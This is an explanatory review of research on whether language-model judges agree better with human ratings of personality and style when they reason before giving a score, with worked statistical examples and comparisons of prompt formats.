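# Does Reasoning Before Rating Improve Language Models' Judgments of Personality and Style?

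## What it means for a model to reason before it rates

A judge model is a large language model that rates or compares texts in place of a human reader. A researcher gives it a piece of writing and a question, such as how warm a reply is or how extraverted a fictional character sounds, and the model returns a number, a label or a choice between two texts. Many researchers also tell the model to write out an analysis before it gives its score. It is unclear whether this improves the scores, although it seems sensible because people who must justify a verdict ought to think harder about it. Few studies have tested the effect directly for personality and style, and most of those are recent.

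In *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey of language models used as judges, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe a judge model's work as scoring, ranking or selection. Researchers use judge models mainly because human readers are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could replace those readers. Fifty-eight people, most of them graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two chatbot answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

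Personality research quickly needs more ratings than a human panel can easily supply. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) studied how a chatbot's prompt changes the personality it projects. They generated 2,160 dialogues in English and Japanese and had a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate each one on five traits, for a total of 10,800 ratings.

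### Traits in a text and traits in a person

The five traits are the Big Five, psychology's standard broad dimensions of personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A person can score anywhere from low to high on each. A scoring prompt in *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* describes each trait to the model through narrower facets. Openness includes fantasy and a feeling for aesthetics, conscientiousness includes order, dutifulness and self-discipline, and extraversion includes assertiveness and gregariousness. Agreeableness includes trust and modesty, and neuroticism includes anxiety, self-consciousness and vulnerability.

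A text's trait expression is how strongly it shows a trait, which can differ from how much of the trait its author has. A shy person can write a bubbly sales email. Nagao and colleagues found something similar in chatbots. When the prompt specified no trait, the same model came across as more conscientious and less open when it played a salesperson or a customer than when it simply chatted. They therefore treat their scores as estimates of the personality a reader would perceive, not of a "true" personality.

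Style also differs from quality, the subject of much of the research on judge models. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared two replies. All seven called the same reply more cautious and the other more direct, but they split five to two on which was better. A judge model could therefore judge style well and still disagree with people about quality, or the reverse.

### What a score is checked against

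Researchers check how good a judge model's scores are by comparing them with a reference rating, which comes from one of three sources. The meaning of a match depends on the source.

When the question concerns the author of a text, the model's ratings are usually checked against the author's self-report. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) uses interviews with 518 adults who had also filled in a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. A match here would show that the interview carries information about how the speakers see themselves. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the model may have misjudged the transcript, the transcript may not have shown the trait, or the questionnaire may be noisy (the openness items in this sample correlated poorly with one another). Near-perfect agreement is also unrealistic.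 In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, model ratings of mental health symptoms correlated with self-reports at .42 on average, and the benchmark for people who know the patient was only .43 to .45. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven commercial models matched self-reported Big Five scores about as well as other people's ratings usually do, or better.

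Human observers are the natural reference for tone and style, because these concern how a text strikes a reader. If a judge model's ratings match theirs, the model reads the text roughly as people do, though people's disagreement with each other limits how close the match can be. Observers' ratings and self-reports can be nearly unrelated. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 151 people and three judge models rate how 25 language models behaved. The human and judge ratings correlated at .51 on average, while the models' own questionnaire answers correlated with the human ratings at just .09.

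The third kind of reference is a label that researchers fix when they make the text, for instance by prompting a model to write as a highly extraverted person. These labels take almost no effort to produce, but a match shows only that the judge model can recover the instruction, and the text does not always reflect the instruction. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), four people read 100 responses that a model had written to a prompted trait, without seeing the prompt. They saw a clear high or low pole in 79% of the responses. For the other 21%, a judge model that disagreed with the label might have read the text correctly.

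### Measuring agreement

Suppose people have rated five messages for warmth on a scale from 1 to 5, and three judge models then rate the same messages. All the scores here are invented.

| Message | Reference rating | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| **Pearson correlation** | | 1.00 | 0.92 | undefined |
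| **Mean absolute error** | | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Pearson correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. For reference ratings *x* and judge scores *y*, with means x̄ and ȳ, the formula is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The correlation formula uses only each rating's distance from the mean of its own set. Judge A rates every message one point too high, so its mean is also one point too high, the shift cancels, and the correlation is a perfect 1. Mean absolute error, the average size of the misses regardless of direction, does capture the shift. It is 1 point for Judge A and 0.2 points for Judge B, which got one message wrong by one point. Mean absolute error can also mislead on its own. Judge C gives every message a 3, so it doesn't distinguish between them and its correlation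 is undefined, yet its error is the same as Judge A's.

Scores from two methods can correlate but differ in level in real data too. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 people talk to a chatbot and then fill in a questionnaire, while a separate model scored the conversations. Of the five traits, extraversion had the highest correlation between the two methods (.58), but the levels they gave for it still differed significantly. Whether that matters depends on how the scores are used. A constant shift doesn't affect a ranking of chatbots by warmth, but it can change which replies fall under a rule such as "rewrite every reply that scores below 3".

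Labels need another statistic, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a person and a judge model each sort 100 messages into warm and not warm, each calls 70 of them warm, and they agree on 80. By chance alone, they would be expected to agree on a proportion of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, here (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A model that called every message warm would agree with the person 70% of the time but have a kappa of zero. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), pairs of human annotators averaged a kappa of 0.801 on 1,994 items.

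Sometimes readers say only which of two messages is warmer. Pair accuracy is then the share of pairs in which the judge model gives the warmer message the higher score, with a tie counted as half. If the model gets six of ten pairs right, gets two wrong and ties two, its accuracy is (6 + 1) / 10, or 70%. A model that gives every message the same score gets 50%, the same as expected from random guessing. The way ties are counted can change a result substantially. The 85% that Zheng and colleagues report falls to 66% when a tie counts as a separate verdict.

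The choice of pairs also affects what human agreement with a judge model shows. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) checked its judge model against human judgments on pairs in which the model had scored one text below 20 for a trait and the other above 70. Agreement on such pairs rules out gross failure, but it is little evidence that the model can tell a fairly warm message from a slightly warmer one.

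### One message, four formats

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, break a rating prompt into a description of the task, a definition of the quality with its criteria, the text itself, and a closing sentence that asks for the rating. The formats below differ mostly in that closing sentence. Take this invented message from a shop:

> Hi Dana, I'm so sorry your lamp arrived cracked. A new one ships today, and you can keep the old one. If anything else goes wrong, write to me directly. Sam

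| Format | Closing instruction | What the judge model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Score-only rating | Give a warmth score from 1 to 5 and nothing else. | 4 |
| Reasoning before rating | Analyse the warmth of the message, then give a score from 1 to 5. | Sam apologises, uses the customer's first name and offers personal help. The middle of the message is purely practical. Score: 4 |
| Rating then explaining | Give a warmth score from 1 to 5, then explain it. | Score: 4. The apology and the offer of direct help are friendly, though the message stays businesslike. |
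| Structured reasoning | Quote the words that show concern, personal address and willingness to help. Rate each from 1 to 5, then give an overall score. | Concern: "so sorry", 4. Personal address: "Hi Dana", 4. Help: "write to me directly", 5. Overall: 4 |

The score is 4 in every row so that the rows differ only in how the model reaches it. This matters because a language model produces text from left to right, and each new piece depends on everything before it. When the analysis comes first, the remark that the middle is "purely practical" becomes part of the model's input and may lower the score. When the score comes first, the explanation cannot influence it, but the request for an explanation still can, because it is in the prompt from the start, as Chiang and Lee point out.

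Prompts vary a good deal within these formats. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), the judge model gives only a number, and the researchers average its most likely scores instead of using the one it prints. *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness* (2025) describes a prompt that asks for a personality label with a reason of at most 50 characters, or perhaps eight words. A model trained to reason may write a long chain of thought even when the prompt asks for only a score.

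### From arithmetic to impressions

Reasoning before rating comes from a technique for word problems. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples into the prompt, each with its intermediate steps written out as sentences. Large models then solved far more multi-step problems, but on single-step problems their performance barely improved or got worse. When the reasoning came after the answer, the models did about as well as with no reasoning.

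In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples from the prompt and just added "Let's think step by step". Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of arithmetic problems but fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on a test of everyday common sense.

The idea reached evaluation prompts within a year or so, at first for tasks that resemble arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often accepted wrong answers to maths questions it could solve. When they told it to work out its own answer before grading, its failures fell from 14 in 20 to 6 in 20. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) applied the term "chain of thought" to ratings of summaries and dialogue, but used it differently. The model writes general evaluation steps from the criteria, these steps go into the prompt, and the rating form ends with "scores ONLY". Since the steps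 contain no analysis of the particular text, G-EVAL is score-only rating with longer instructions.

There is good reason to doubt that chain of thought's success in arithmetic carries over to rating warmth or extraversion. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, gathered 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points in symbolic reasoning and 12.3 in mathematics. Outside those fields and logic, average performance was 56.8 with it and 56.1 without. They traced much of the benefit to carrying out calculations, where each written step holds a result that the next step needs. Judging a person doesn't involve steps of that kind, because no agreed rule fixes how many points an apology is worth. Sam's use of Dana's first name could be friendliness or company policy, so inferring warmth from it is plausible but can't be checked like a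 line of algebra.

The evidence for this doubt is far from conclusive. Most of those comparisons used questions with one right answer, and the few about evaluation had mixed results, with no gain in essay scoring but a large gain in one set of dialogue ratings. Apart from any help with calculation, writing an analysis might also bring in cues that a quick answer would miss. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well models read people in persuasion scenarios, turning on step-by-step thinking raised the largest model's accuracy on emotion from 41.0% to 48.75%, but lowered accuracy on the speakers' intent in all three model sizes.

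## Whether the explanation comes before the score, after it or not at all

A judge model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an analysis can influence the score only if it comes first.

In symbols, let x be the prompt, including the text to rate, s the score and r the explanation. If the score comes first, the model produces the two with probability

P(s, r | x) = P(s | x) · P(r | s, x)

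The factor for the score doesn't contain r. A researcher could cut off every reply after the number and the scores would stay the same. If the explanation comes first, the probability of a score is a weighted average over all the explanations the model might write:

P(s | x′) = Σᵣ P(r | x′) · P(s | r, x′)

In an example with invented figures, a model repeatedly analyzes Sam's message about the broken lamp and then rates its warmth. In half of the runs, the model focuses on the practical middle of the message, and it gives a 5 in 10% of them. In the other half, it focuses on the apology and gives a 5 in 60% of them. Across all the runs, 35% of its scores are 5s.

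The prompt is x in one formula and x′ in the other because the instructions differ, and instructions can change a score on their own. Comparing score-only rating with reasoning before rating changes both the instructions and the analysis, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Asking for the explanation after the score helps separate them, because only the request for an explanation, not the explanation itself, can then affect the score.

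### ChatGPT with four output formats

Chiang and Lee compared these formats in 2023 with ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5, so their numbers are not a guide to current models. They mainly used the 1,600 news summaries in SummEval. Three crowd workers and two experts had rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. ChatGPT rated every summary 20 times, and Chiang and Lee correlated the average of those ratings with the average human rating.

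Besides the three formats above, they tried a free answer, asking how coherent the summary is on a scale of 1 to 5 without limiting the form of the reply. The table gives Pearson correlations with the human ratings.

| Output format | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-only rating | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| Score-only rating with evaluation steps | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 |
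| Free answer | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| Rating then explaining | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| Reasoning before rating | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

Reasoning before rating had the highest correlation on three of the four criteria. On relevance, rating then explaining did better, and the free answer did slightly worse than score-only rating. Averaged over the four criteria, the correlation was 0.35 for score-only rating, 0.43 for the free answer, 0.50 for rating then explaining and 0.52 for reasoning before rating. Rating then explaining therefore achieved about 85% of the improvement over score-only rating, even though the explanation came too late to affect the score. Chiang and Lee did not find either order significantly better. They advised researchers to ask for an explanation either before or after the rating, or to average the ratings from both orders.

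The other data set, Topical-Chat, has 360 dialogue replies with human ratings. Explaining the score afterwards raised the correlation with those ratings from 0.408 to 0.524 for naturalness and from 0.358 to 0.580 for how well a reply used a supplied fact, but barely changed it for engagingness (0.557 to 0.567). The figures for reasoning before rating are less trustworthy here because they are identical under two methods of calculation that give different results for every other format. This looks like a copying error.

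The "evaluation steps" in the table are the ones that G-EVAL adds to the prompt. For coherence, the steps are to find the article's main points, check whether the summary presents them in a logical order, and assign a score. Liu and colleagues measured a small benefit with GPT-4, whose average rank correlation with human ratings on SummEval was 0.514 with the steps and 0.500 without them. With ChatGPT, the steps significantly raised the correlation on three criteria and significantly lowered it on fluency. On Topical-Chat, they made no significant difference on three criteria and lowered the correlation on the fourth. Chiang and Lee weren't surprised, because the steps often paraphrase the criteria. Since the steps are the same for every text, these results are weak evidence about whether reasoning before rating helps.

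### Why a later explanation might still help

Chiang and Lee suggest why ratings improve when the model explains them afterwards. They propose that ChatGPT tends to give ratings that are easy to explain when the prompt demands an explanation, and that ratings close to human ones are easier to explain. This is plausible, since ratings given with reasons may well differ from ratings given alone in a model's training text.

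They did not test this account, and the free-answer results suggest that it is not a full explanation. The free-answer prompt includes no request for reasons, and ChatGPT mostly replied with only a number, as it did under the score-only prompt. Yet the free-answer prompt produced about half of the total average gain. Requesting an explanation after the score added nothing further for consistency and fluency. It did improve the results for coherence (0.460 to 0.557) and relevance (0.324 to 0.509), so ease of explanation might contribute to the gains on those two criteria.

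Asking for only a score may itself make the ratings worse. Chiang and Lee also lowered the temperature, which controls how random the model's replies are, from 1 to 0.3. The correlation for coherence fell from 0.450 to 0.356 under the score-only prompt with evaluation steps, but barely changed when the model rated and then explained (0.557 to 0.548). Liu and colleagues had noticed that one number, such as 3 on a five-point scale, often dominates a judge model's scores. At a low temperature, repeated ratings would then be nearly all the same, and averaging them would do little to distinguish one summary from another. This could explain the fall, but it is a guess. Adding an instruction to act as a human annotator also cut the score-only prompt's correlation for coherence, to 0.308, while the correlation for rating then explaining stayed at 0.526.

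A control prompt that asks for a score and then for something irrelevant to it, such as a list of the names in the text, would help settle this. If agreement with people rose as much as it does when the prompt asks for an explanation, ease of explanation could not be the reason.

### Later tests with prompted judge models

Whether a model gives its reasons before or after the score can change the score substantially. In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) had GPT models rate 25 sets of machine-written dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). One version of GPT-4 gave an average of 3.26 when the score came first and 5.34 when the reasons came first, although the reasons were similar. A later version's averages hardly differed (7.69 and 7.54). Chen and colleagues did not collect human ratings, so the results don't show which average was more accurate.

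Their prompt contained special rules, such as weighing the number of issues above their impact. When they removed the rules, most scores fell and the differences between formats shrank. Chiang and Lee found something similar. The published G-EVAL prompt for fluency used a different scale and criteria from those the human raters had used, and this mismatch significantly lowered the correlation with the human ratings when ChatGPT wrote its analysis first. They thought ChatGPT probably follows the written criteria more closely when it has to write an analysis. If so, reasoning before rating should help only when the criteria describe what the human raters responded to. If a warmth rubric gives points for apologies, for example, reasoning first could move the scores further from the ratings of people who went by their overall impression.

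*BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on agreement with people. It mainly presents a way to score conversations without generating any text, but an appendix compares the output orders directly. The judge models rated user satisfaction in 700 real chatbot sessions, which experts had also rated from 1 to 5. Under the rubric, insults and sarcasm from the user indicate a 1 and strong praise a 5, so the task is closer to reading tone than most tests of judge models are. Two of the formats include an explanation, and their prompts list the same steps and differ mainly in whether the score or the explanation comes first.

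Sun and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, it corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, but it counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Judge model | Score-only rating | Rating then explaining | Reasoning before rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.620 | 0.587 | 0.577 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.697 | 0.733 | 0.690 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.565 | 0.564 | 0.245 |

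Reasoning before rating did worst with all three models. For the two Qwen3 models the gaps are at most 0.043, and their best results varied by 0.02 to 0.03 across subsets of the data, so chance could account for much of the difference. Agreement for Qwen2.5-14B fell far too much for chance to be a likely explanation. Its Pearson correlation fell much less than its agreement, from 0.582 with score-only rating to 0.476. The model therefore ranked the sessions somewhat worse, but much of the lost agreement must come from scores at the wrong level or with the wrong spread.

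Qwen3-Max did best when the explanation came after the score, where it can't have affected it, and reasoning first was no better than giving a bare number. These results don't support Sun and colleagues' conclusion that stronger models benefit from explicit reasoning. They look more like the effect Chiang and Lee found from asking for an explanation. The test of reasoning was also weak, because the explanation was only one sentence long. A longer analysis might pick up cues that one sentence leaves out, or it might make the judgment worse.

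Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, also preferred the score first. They were studying ways to push a model's writing towards or away from a topic, and they used a 32-billion-parameter judge model to rate the results from 0 to 2. The prompt they started from asks for an explanation and then a score. They report that agreement with human raters was higher with the order reversed, but they give no figures for the original order. With the score first, the judge's weighted kappa with the human raters was 0.779 for whether a text contained the intended topic, 0.620 for fluency and 0.456 for whether it followed the instruction. The human raters were the researchers themselves, who rated the texts without knowing which method had produced them.

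Macocco and colleagues also had a practical reason for the change. They needed only the scores, and putting the number first cut each judgment from 150 tokens to about 10. That leaves hardly any room for an explanation after the number, so any benefit must come from the prompt or from preventing a poor analysis from influencing the score.

### Judge models trained to explain their scores

The judge models discussed so far were only prompted. With fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, explanations can improve a model's scores even when the score comes first. An explanation still cannot affect the score written before it, but training the model to write both adjusts the weights it uses to produce later scores.

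In *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring*, Do, Ryu and Lee (2025) trained a small model, T5-large, to score school essays and produce rationales for the scores. To create the rationales for training, they gave a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, the scores that human graders had assigned and had it write one sentence explaining each. The essays came from a standard collection of nearly 13,000, with separate scores for qualities such as content, organization and style.

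Do and colleagues trained one version to give the score first, another to give the rationale first, and a third without rationales. The table shows agreement with the human graders, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size.

| Quality scored | No rationale | Rationale then score | Score then rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 11 | 0.664 | 0.682 | 0.711 |
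| Style | 0.684 | 0.702 | 0.719 |
| Word choice | 0.647 | 0.642 | 0.693 |
| Voice | 0.548 | 0.524 | 0.623 |

Learning to write rationales improved scoring on average in either order, but more so when the score came first. For word choice and voice, the version that wrote its rationale first did slightly worse than the one trained without rationales. Voice, the scored quality closest to personality, showed the largest gap between the two orders, but this result is among the least certain because only one of the eight essay tasks, with 723 essays, has scores for voice.

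Do and colleagues argue that a score gives the rationale something definite to explain, and that without one the small model may struggle to write a rationale that fits the right number. The training data probably contributes too, because Llama was given the correct score for every rationale it wrote. A small model that writes the rationale first has to imitate the explanation of a score it hasn't yet produced, and if it guesses wrong, the mistaken rationale becomes part of the input for the score. A prompted judge model doesn't face quite this problem, so applying the result to one would require further evidence. Llama graded poorly when it had to supply its own scores along with the rationales, with an average agreement of only 0.401.

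Training can also offset some of the harm from explaining first. Sun and colleagues tested M-Prometheus, a version of Qwen2.5-14B that its developers had trained to write feedback and then a score. Its alpha was 0.49, twice the 0.245 for Qwen2.5-14B without this training when it also explained first, but below the 0.565 for the untrained model when it gave only a score. The comparison puts M-Prometheus at some disadvantage because its training data were mostly English and the sessions were Chinese.

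Sun and colleagues propose using a small regression model to predict the score from the judge model's internal activations, with no written explanation. On Qwen2.5-14B, this method reached 0.69. However, unlike M-Prometheus, the regression model was trained on expert ratings of sessions from the same collection. Comparing its 0.69 with M-Prometheus's 0.49 therefore doesn't separate the effect of writing an explanation from the effect of relevant training data.

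### Requested and forced direct answers

Measuring what reasoning adds requires a comparison without reasoning, which is hard to get. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) examined 20 published comparisons and found that only four constrained the direct answer. In the other 16, the model could write out its reasoning even when it was meant to answer directly.

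Many models show their working even when told not to. Ariel and colleagues gave 29 open-weight models problems in mathematics, logic and language and asked for only the final answer. They counted replies of more than 16 tokens as long. On average, 43% of replies were long on each of two mathematics tests, and 32% on the logic and language test. Some long replies only restated the question, but about two thirds of those on the mathematics tests contained reasoning. When told more bluntly not to show working "under any circumstances", models still gave long replies to grade-school mathematics problems a third of the time.

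They call this kind of comparison a requested baseline. For a forced baseline, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the reply off after at most 16 more tokens, which left almost no room to reason. The choice of baseline can greatly change how much chain of thought appears to help. Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model on the mathematics tests, ran with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. On a set of competition mathematics problems, chain of thought raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over the requested baseline and by 16.0 points over the forced one.

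Most of that difference comes from the reasoning in the requested answers. Let w be the share of requested answers that are long. If long answers are about as accurate as chain of thought and short ones about as accurate as forced answers, then

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

For Qwen4-Max, w was 0.79, so the formula gives 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 that Ariel and colleagues measured. When they switched from one baseline to the other, it also changed which model gained more from chain of thought in about one in five pairs of models.

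The study doesn't cover ratings, and the problem may be smaller there. A rating prompt asks for one digit, and in 2023 ChatGPT mostly gave only that, even when it was free to write more. A newer judge model may not do the same. The correction also didn't help on a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, where chain of thought added a median of only 0.7 points and the length of a reply didn't indicate whether it contained reasoning. If the benefit for ratings of warmth or extraversion is similarly small, a little unnoticed reasoning in the comparison group could hide it entirely.

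Ariel and colleagues cite documentation in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say that their current flagship models reason by default and no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. When such a model prints the score before the explanation, it may already have worked through a long analysis, so the order of the output doesn't show whether the score followed from reasoning. The only way to get a direct answer from such a model is to ask for one or to write the start of its reply, and writing the start can change how some models answer.

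### What a fair comparison must control

A test of reasoning before rating on personality or style should also include rating then explaining and score-only rating. The difference between the two formats that ask for an explanation estimates the effect of writing the analysis first. The difference between score-only rating and rating then explaining estimates the effect of asking for an explanation. The criteria, the scale and the rest of the prompt should be identical, and the criteria should be the ones the human raters used. Otherwise, a model that follows its criteria more closely after an analysis may match the human ratings less well.

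When the model reasons before rating, a single run's score depends on whichever analysis the model happens to write, while averaging 20 runs averages over 20 analyses. Each format should therefore have the same number of runs, the same temperature and the same method of turning the output into a score. A printed digit in one format would not be comparable to an average of several digits weighted by their probabilities in another.

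The wording of a direct request affects how often models reason, so the comparison should use several wordings. Researchers should say whether they requested or forced the direct answer, how many replies contained more than a number, and whether a built-in reasoning mode was on. They should also report both a correlation and a measure of error. With Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation alone would have shown little of the loss in accuracy.

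## Free-form reasoning about a person's traits

A free-form prompt tells the judge model to reason about a person in its own words before scoring their traits, without taking it through questionnaire items or named dimensions. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) uses a typical version. The model summarizes the emotional tone and main themes of an interview, identifies words or behaviors that point to each Big Five trait, and justifies its scores in two or three sentences. It then scores each trait from 1 to 5.

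### How a cue becomes a score

Suppose a woman says this in an interview (the excerpt is invented):

> My sister had a baby in March, so I took over the accounts at her shop. I made a checklist for every supplier. I still missed two invoices the first month and couldn't sleep over it, so I rang both suppliers and sorted it out. I don't see many people after work at the moment.

To score her conscientiousness, the model first has to find the relevant cues, which are the checklist, the missed invoices and the phone calls. Its analysis could easily focus on the checklist, the most stereotypical sign of an organized person, and leave out the invoices. The full excerpt is still in the model's input when it gives the score, but the analysis may lead it to give the checklist too much weight.

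Next, the model has to say what each cue implies. The checklist could be the habit of an orderly person, the precaution of a forgetful one or an instruction from her sister. Losing sleep might indicate neuroticism or be an ordinary reaction to a new responsibility. Seeing few people after work could suggest low extraversion, but "at the moment" suggests she is just busy. Traits are lasting tendencies, so one difficult month is weak evidence about any of them.

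Finally, the model has to combine the cues. No rule determines how many missed invoices cancel out a checklist, so a 3 and a 4.5 are both defensible. The score also depends on whom she is compared with. She might compare herself with a meticulous sister and report a 2, while the model compares her with people in general.

The excerpt contains almost nothing about openness, but the prompt requires a score for that trait too. The model has to use some default, and a fluent justification can hide this. In a separate prompt for questionnaire items, Zhu, Jin and Coifman defined a 3 as "Neutral or unclear", which gives a trait with no evidence the same score as a middling one.

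### Interviews checked against self-reports

Zhu, Jin and Coifman interviewed 555 American adults about their daily lives, a difficult experience, how they coped, a recent bad event and a recent good one. They analyzed the 518 who completed the ten-item BFI-10 questionnaire about themselves. The transcripts averaged almost 3,000 words. The researchers removed punctuation, repeated words and filler phrases, which may have erased some cues to tone, such as hesitation.

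The study compared a direct prompt with a chain-of-thought prompt on GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B. The highest correlation with the self-reports was 0.25, for GPT-4.1 Mini's conscientiousness scores under the direct prompt, and no model exceeded 0.15 on any other trait. Scores on every trait except openness were typically off by more than a point. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain these results, because GPT-4o Mini gave very similar trait scores when it rated 50 of the participants three times.

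Reasoning noticeably changed the distribution of scores only for Llama, whose mix of low, moderate and high scores moved somewhat closer to that of the self-reports. Its scores for individuals were still inaccurate. With reasoning, Llama put only 14% of people in the correct band for agreeableness, although it was within one band for 89%. A model that rated everyone moderate would always be within one band, so the 89% is little evidence that Llama could tell people apart.

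The comparison has two problems. According to the main text, the direct prompt asked for scores straight away, but its printed template contains the same three reasoning steps as the chain-of-thought template. If the researchers used that template, they compared two versions of the same prompt. The DeepSeek model is also a poor test of answering without reasoning. DeepSeek made it by training a Llama model on the outputs of its reasoning model, R1, so the model may have reasoned under either prompt.

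The paper's account of score bias is also inconsistent. The results section reports that the models gave too many moderate and high scores and too few low ones for the five traits, but too few high scores and too many low ones for the questionnaire items. That difference could be real, since the prompts differed. But the discussion describes a "central tendency bias" in which the models avoid moderate trait scores and favor extremes, which is the opposite of a central tendency. The bands may also have inflated the number of high scores from the models, because a model's 3.5 counted as high while a self-report had to reach 4.

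*Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) has a clearer comparison on the same 518 interviews. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 Mini a direct prompt that asks only for scores. The table shows the scores' Pearson correlations with the self-reports.

| Trait | Direct prompt | Chain of thought | Change with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
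| Openness | 0.020 | 0.051 | +0.031 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.250 | 0.236 | −0.014 |
| Extraversion | 0.041 | 0.005 | −0.036 |
| Agreeableness | 0.132 | 0.133 | +0.001 |
| Neuroticism | 0.065 | −0.009 | −0.074 |

With 518 people, a correlation needs to be at least about 0.09 to be distinguishable from zero. Only the correlations for conscientiousness and agreeableness reach that level, and reasoning made almost no difference to either. The 0.250 for conscientiousness matches the best result in the first paper, so the two papers may report the same runs. In that case, the reasoning steps in the first paper's direct template are probably a printing mistake, and the two papers together provide one piece of evidence.

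Both papers suggest that personality shows in overall tone and meaning, and that step-by-step reasoning doesn't capture these well. This is plausible, but neither paper tests it. The correlations would look much the same if the transcripts contained little information about the self-reports.

### An earlier gain with GPT-3.5

Chain of thought had looked more promising in 2023. In *Is ChatGPT a Good Personality Recognizer?*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 classify writers as high or low in each Big Five trait, then compared its answers with labels based on the writers' self-reports. They used 2,467 stream-of-consciousness essays by psychology students (the Essays data set) and tweets by 294 people (PAN). Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised average accuracy from 57.4% to 57.8% on Essays and from 57.3% to 60.7% on PAN.

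These gains are tiny, amounting to five more correct labels on each data set. Ji and colleagues tested the prompts on a tenth of each data set, and their percentages correspond to 248 essays and 30 Twitter users, or 1,240 and 150 labels at five traits per author. On Essays, chain of thought got 12 more labels right for openness but 7 fewer for conscientiousness. In a later analysis that seems to cover all of PAN, chain of thought was only 55.5% accurate, below the direct prompt's accuracy on the 30 test users. There is no direct-prompt result for the whole set.

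It's also doubtful that the reasoning came before the rating. The chain-of-thought prompt still included the instruction "Only return Low or High". In Ji and colleagues' example reply, GPT-3.5 gives the level for each trait first, then a reason in brackets. Each reason could therefore have influenced the labels for later traits, but not its own. The example also shows how the combining step can fail. GPT-3.5 rated the author low in extraversion and gave as its reason that the essay mentioned feeling both shy and outgoing at different times.

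Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, criticize the study for reporting only accuracy, which can be fairly high even if a model calls every author high in a trait. The objection is sound, but it matters less for Essays, where the classes are almost equal in size and calling everyone high would get only about half the labels right. They also think Ji's benchmark, a trained system with about 80% accuracy on Essays, is inflated, because most published results are between 55% and 65%. If they are right, GPT-3.5 was about as good as most trained systems, whether or not it reasoned first.

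### Longer trait descriptions without reasoning

Di Cursi and colleagues tested whether a fuller prompt helps when the model isn't asked to reason. GPT-4 and four small open models judged whether a trait was present in student essays, Facebook updates or Reddit posts, and had to answer with a single digit. The short prompt only named the trait, while the enriched prompt added a description, facets and lists of adjectives. GPT-4 received only the short prompt.

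The enriched prompt greatly reduced invalid replies. Phi-3, one of the small models, gave invalid replies for at least 80% of the essays under the short prompt and for none under the enriched one. But the enriched prompt also made the models more likely to say that the trait was present. The template may be partly responsible, because it describes at length the characteristics that call for a 1 but gives only adjectives for a 0. This shift occasionally helped by offsetting the opposite bias, as when Mistral's judgments of agreeableness in Facebook updates became the most balanced in the study.

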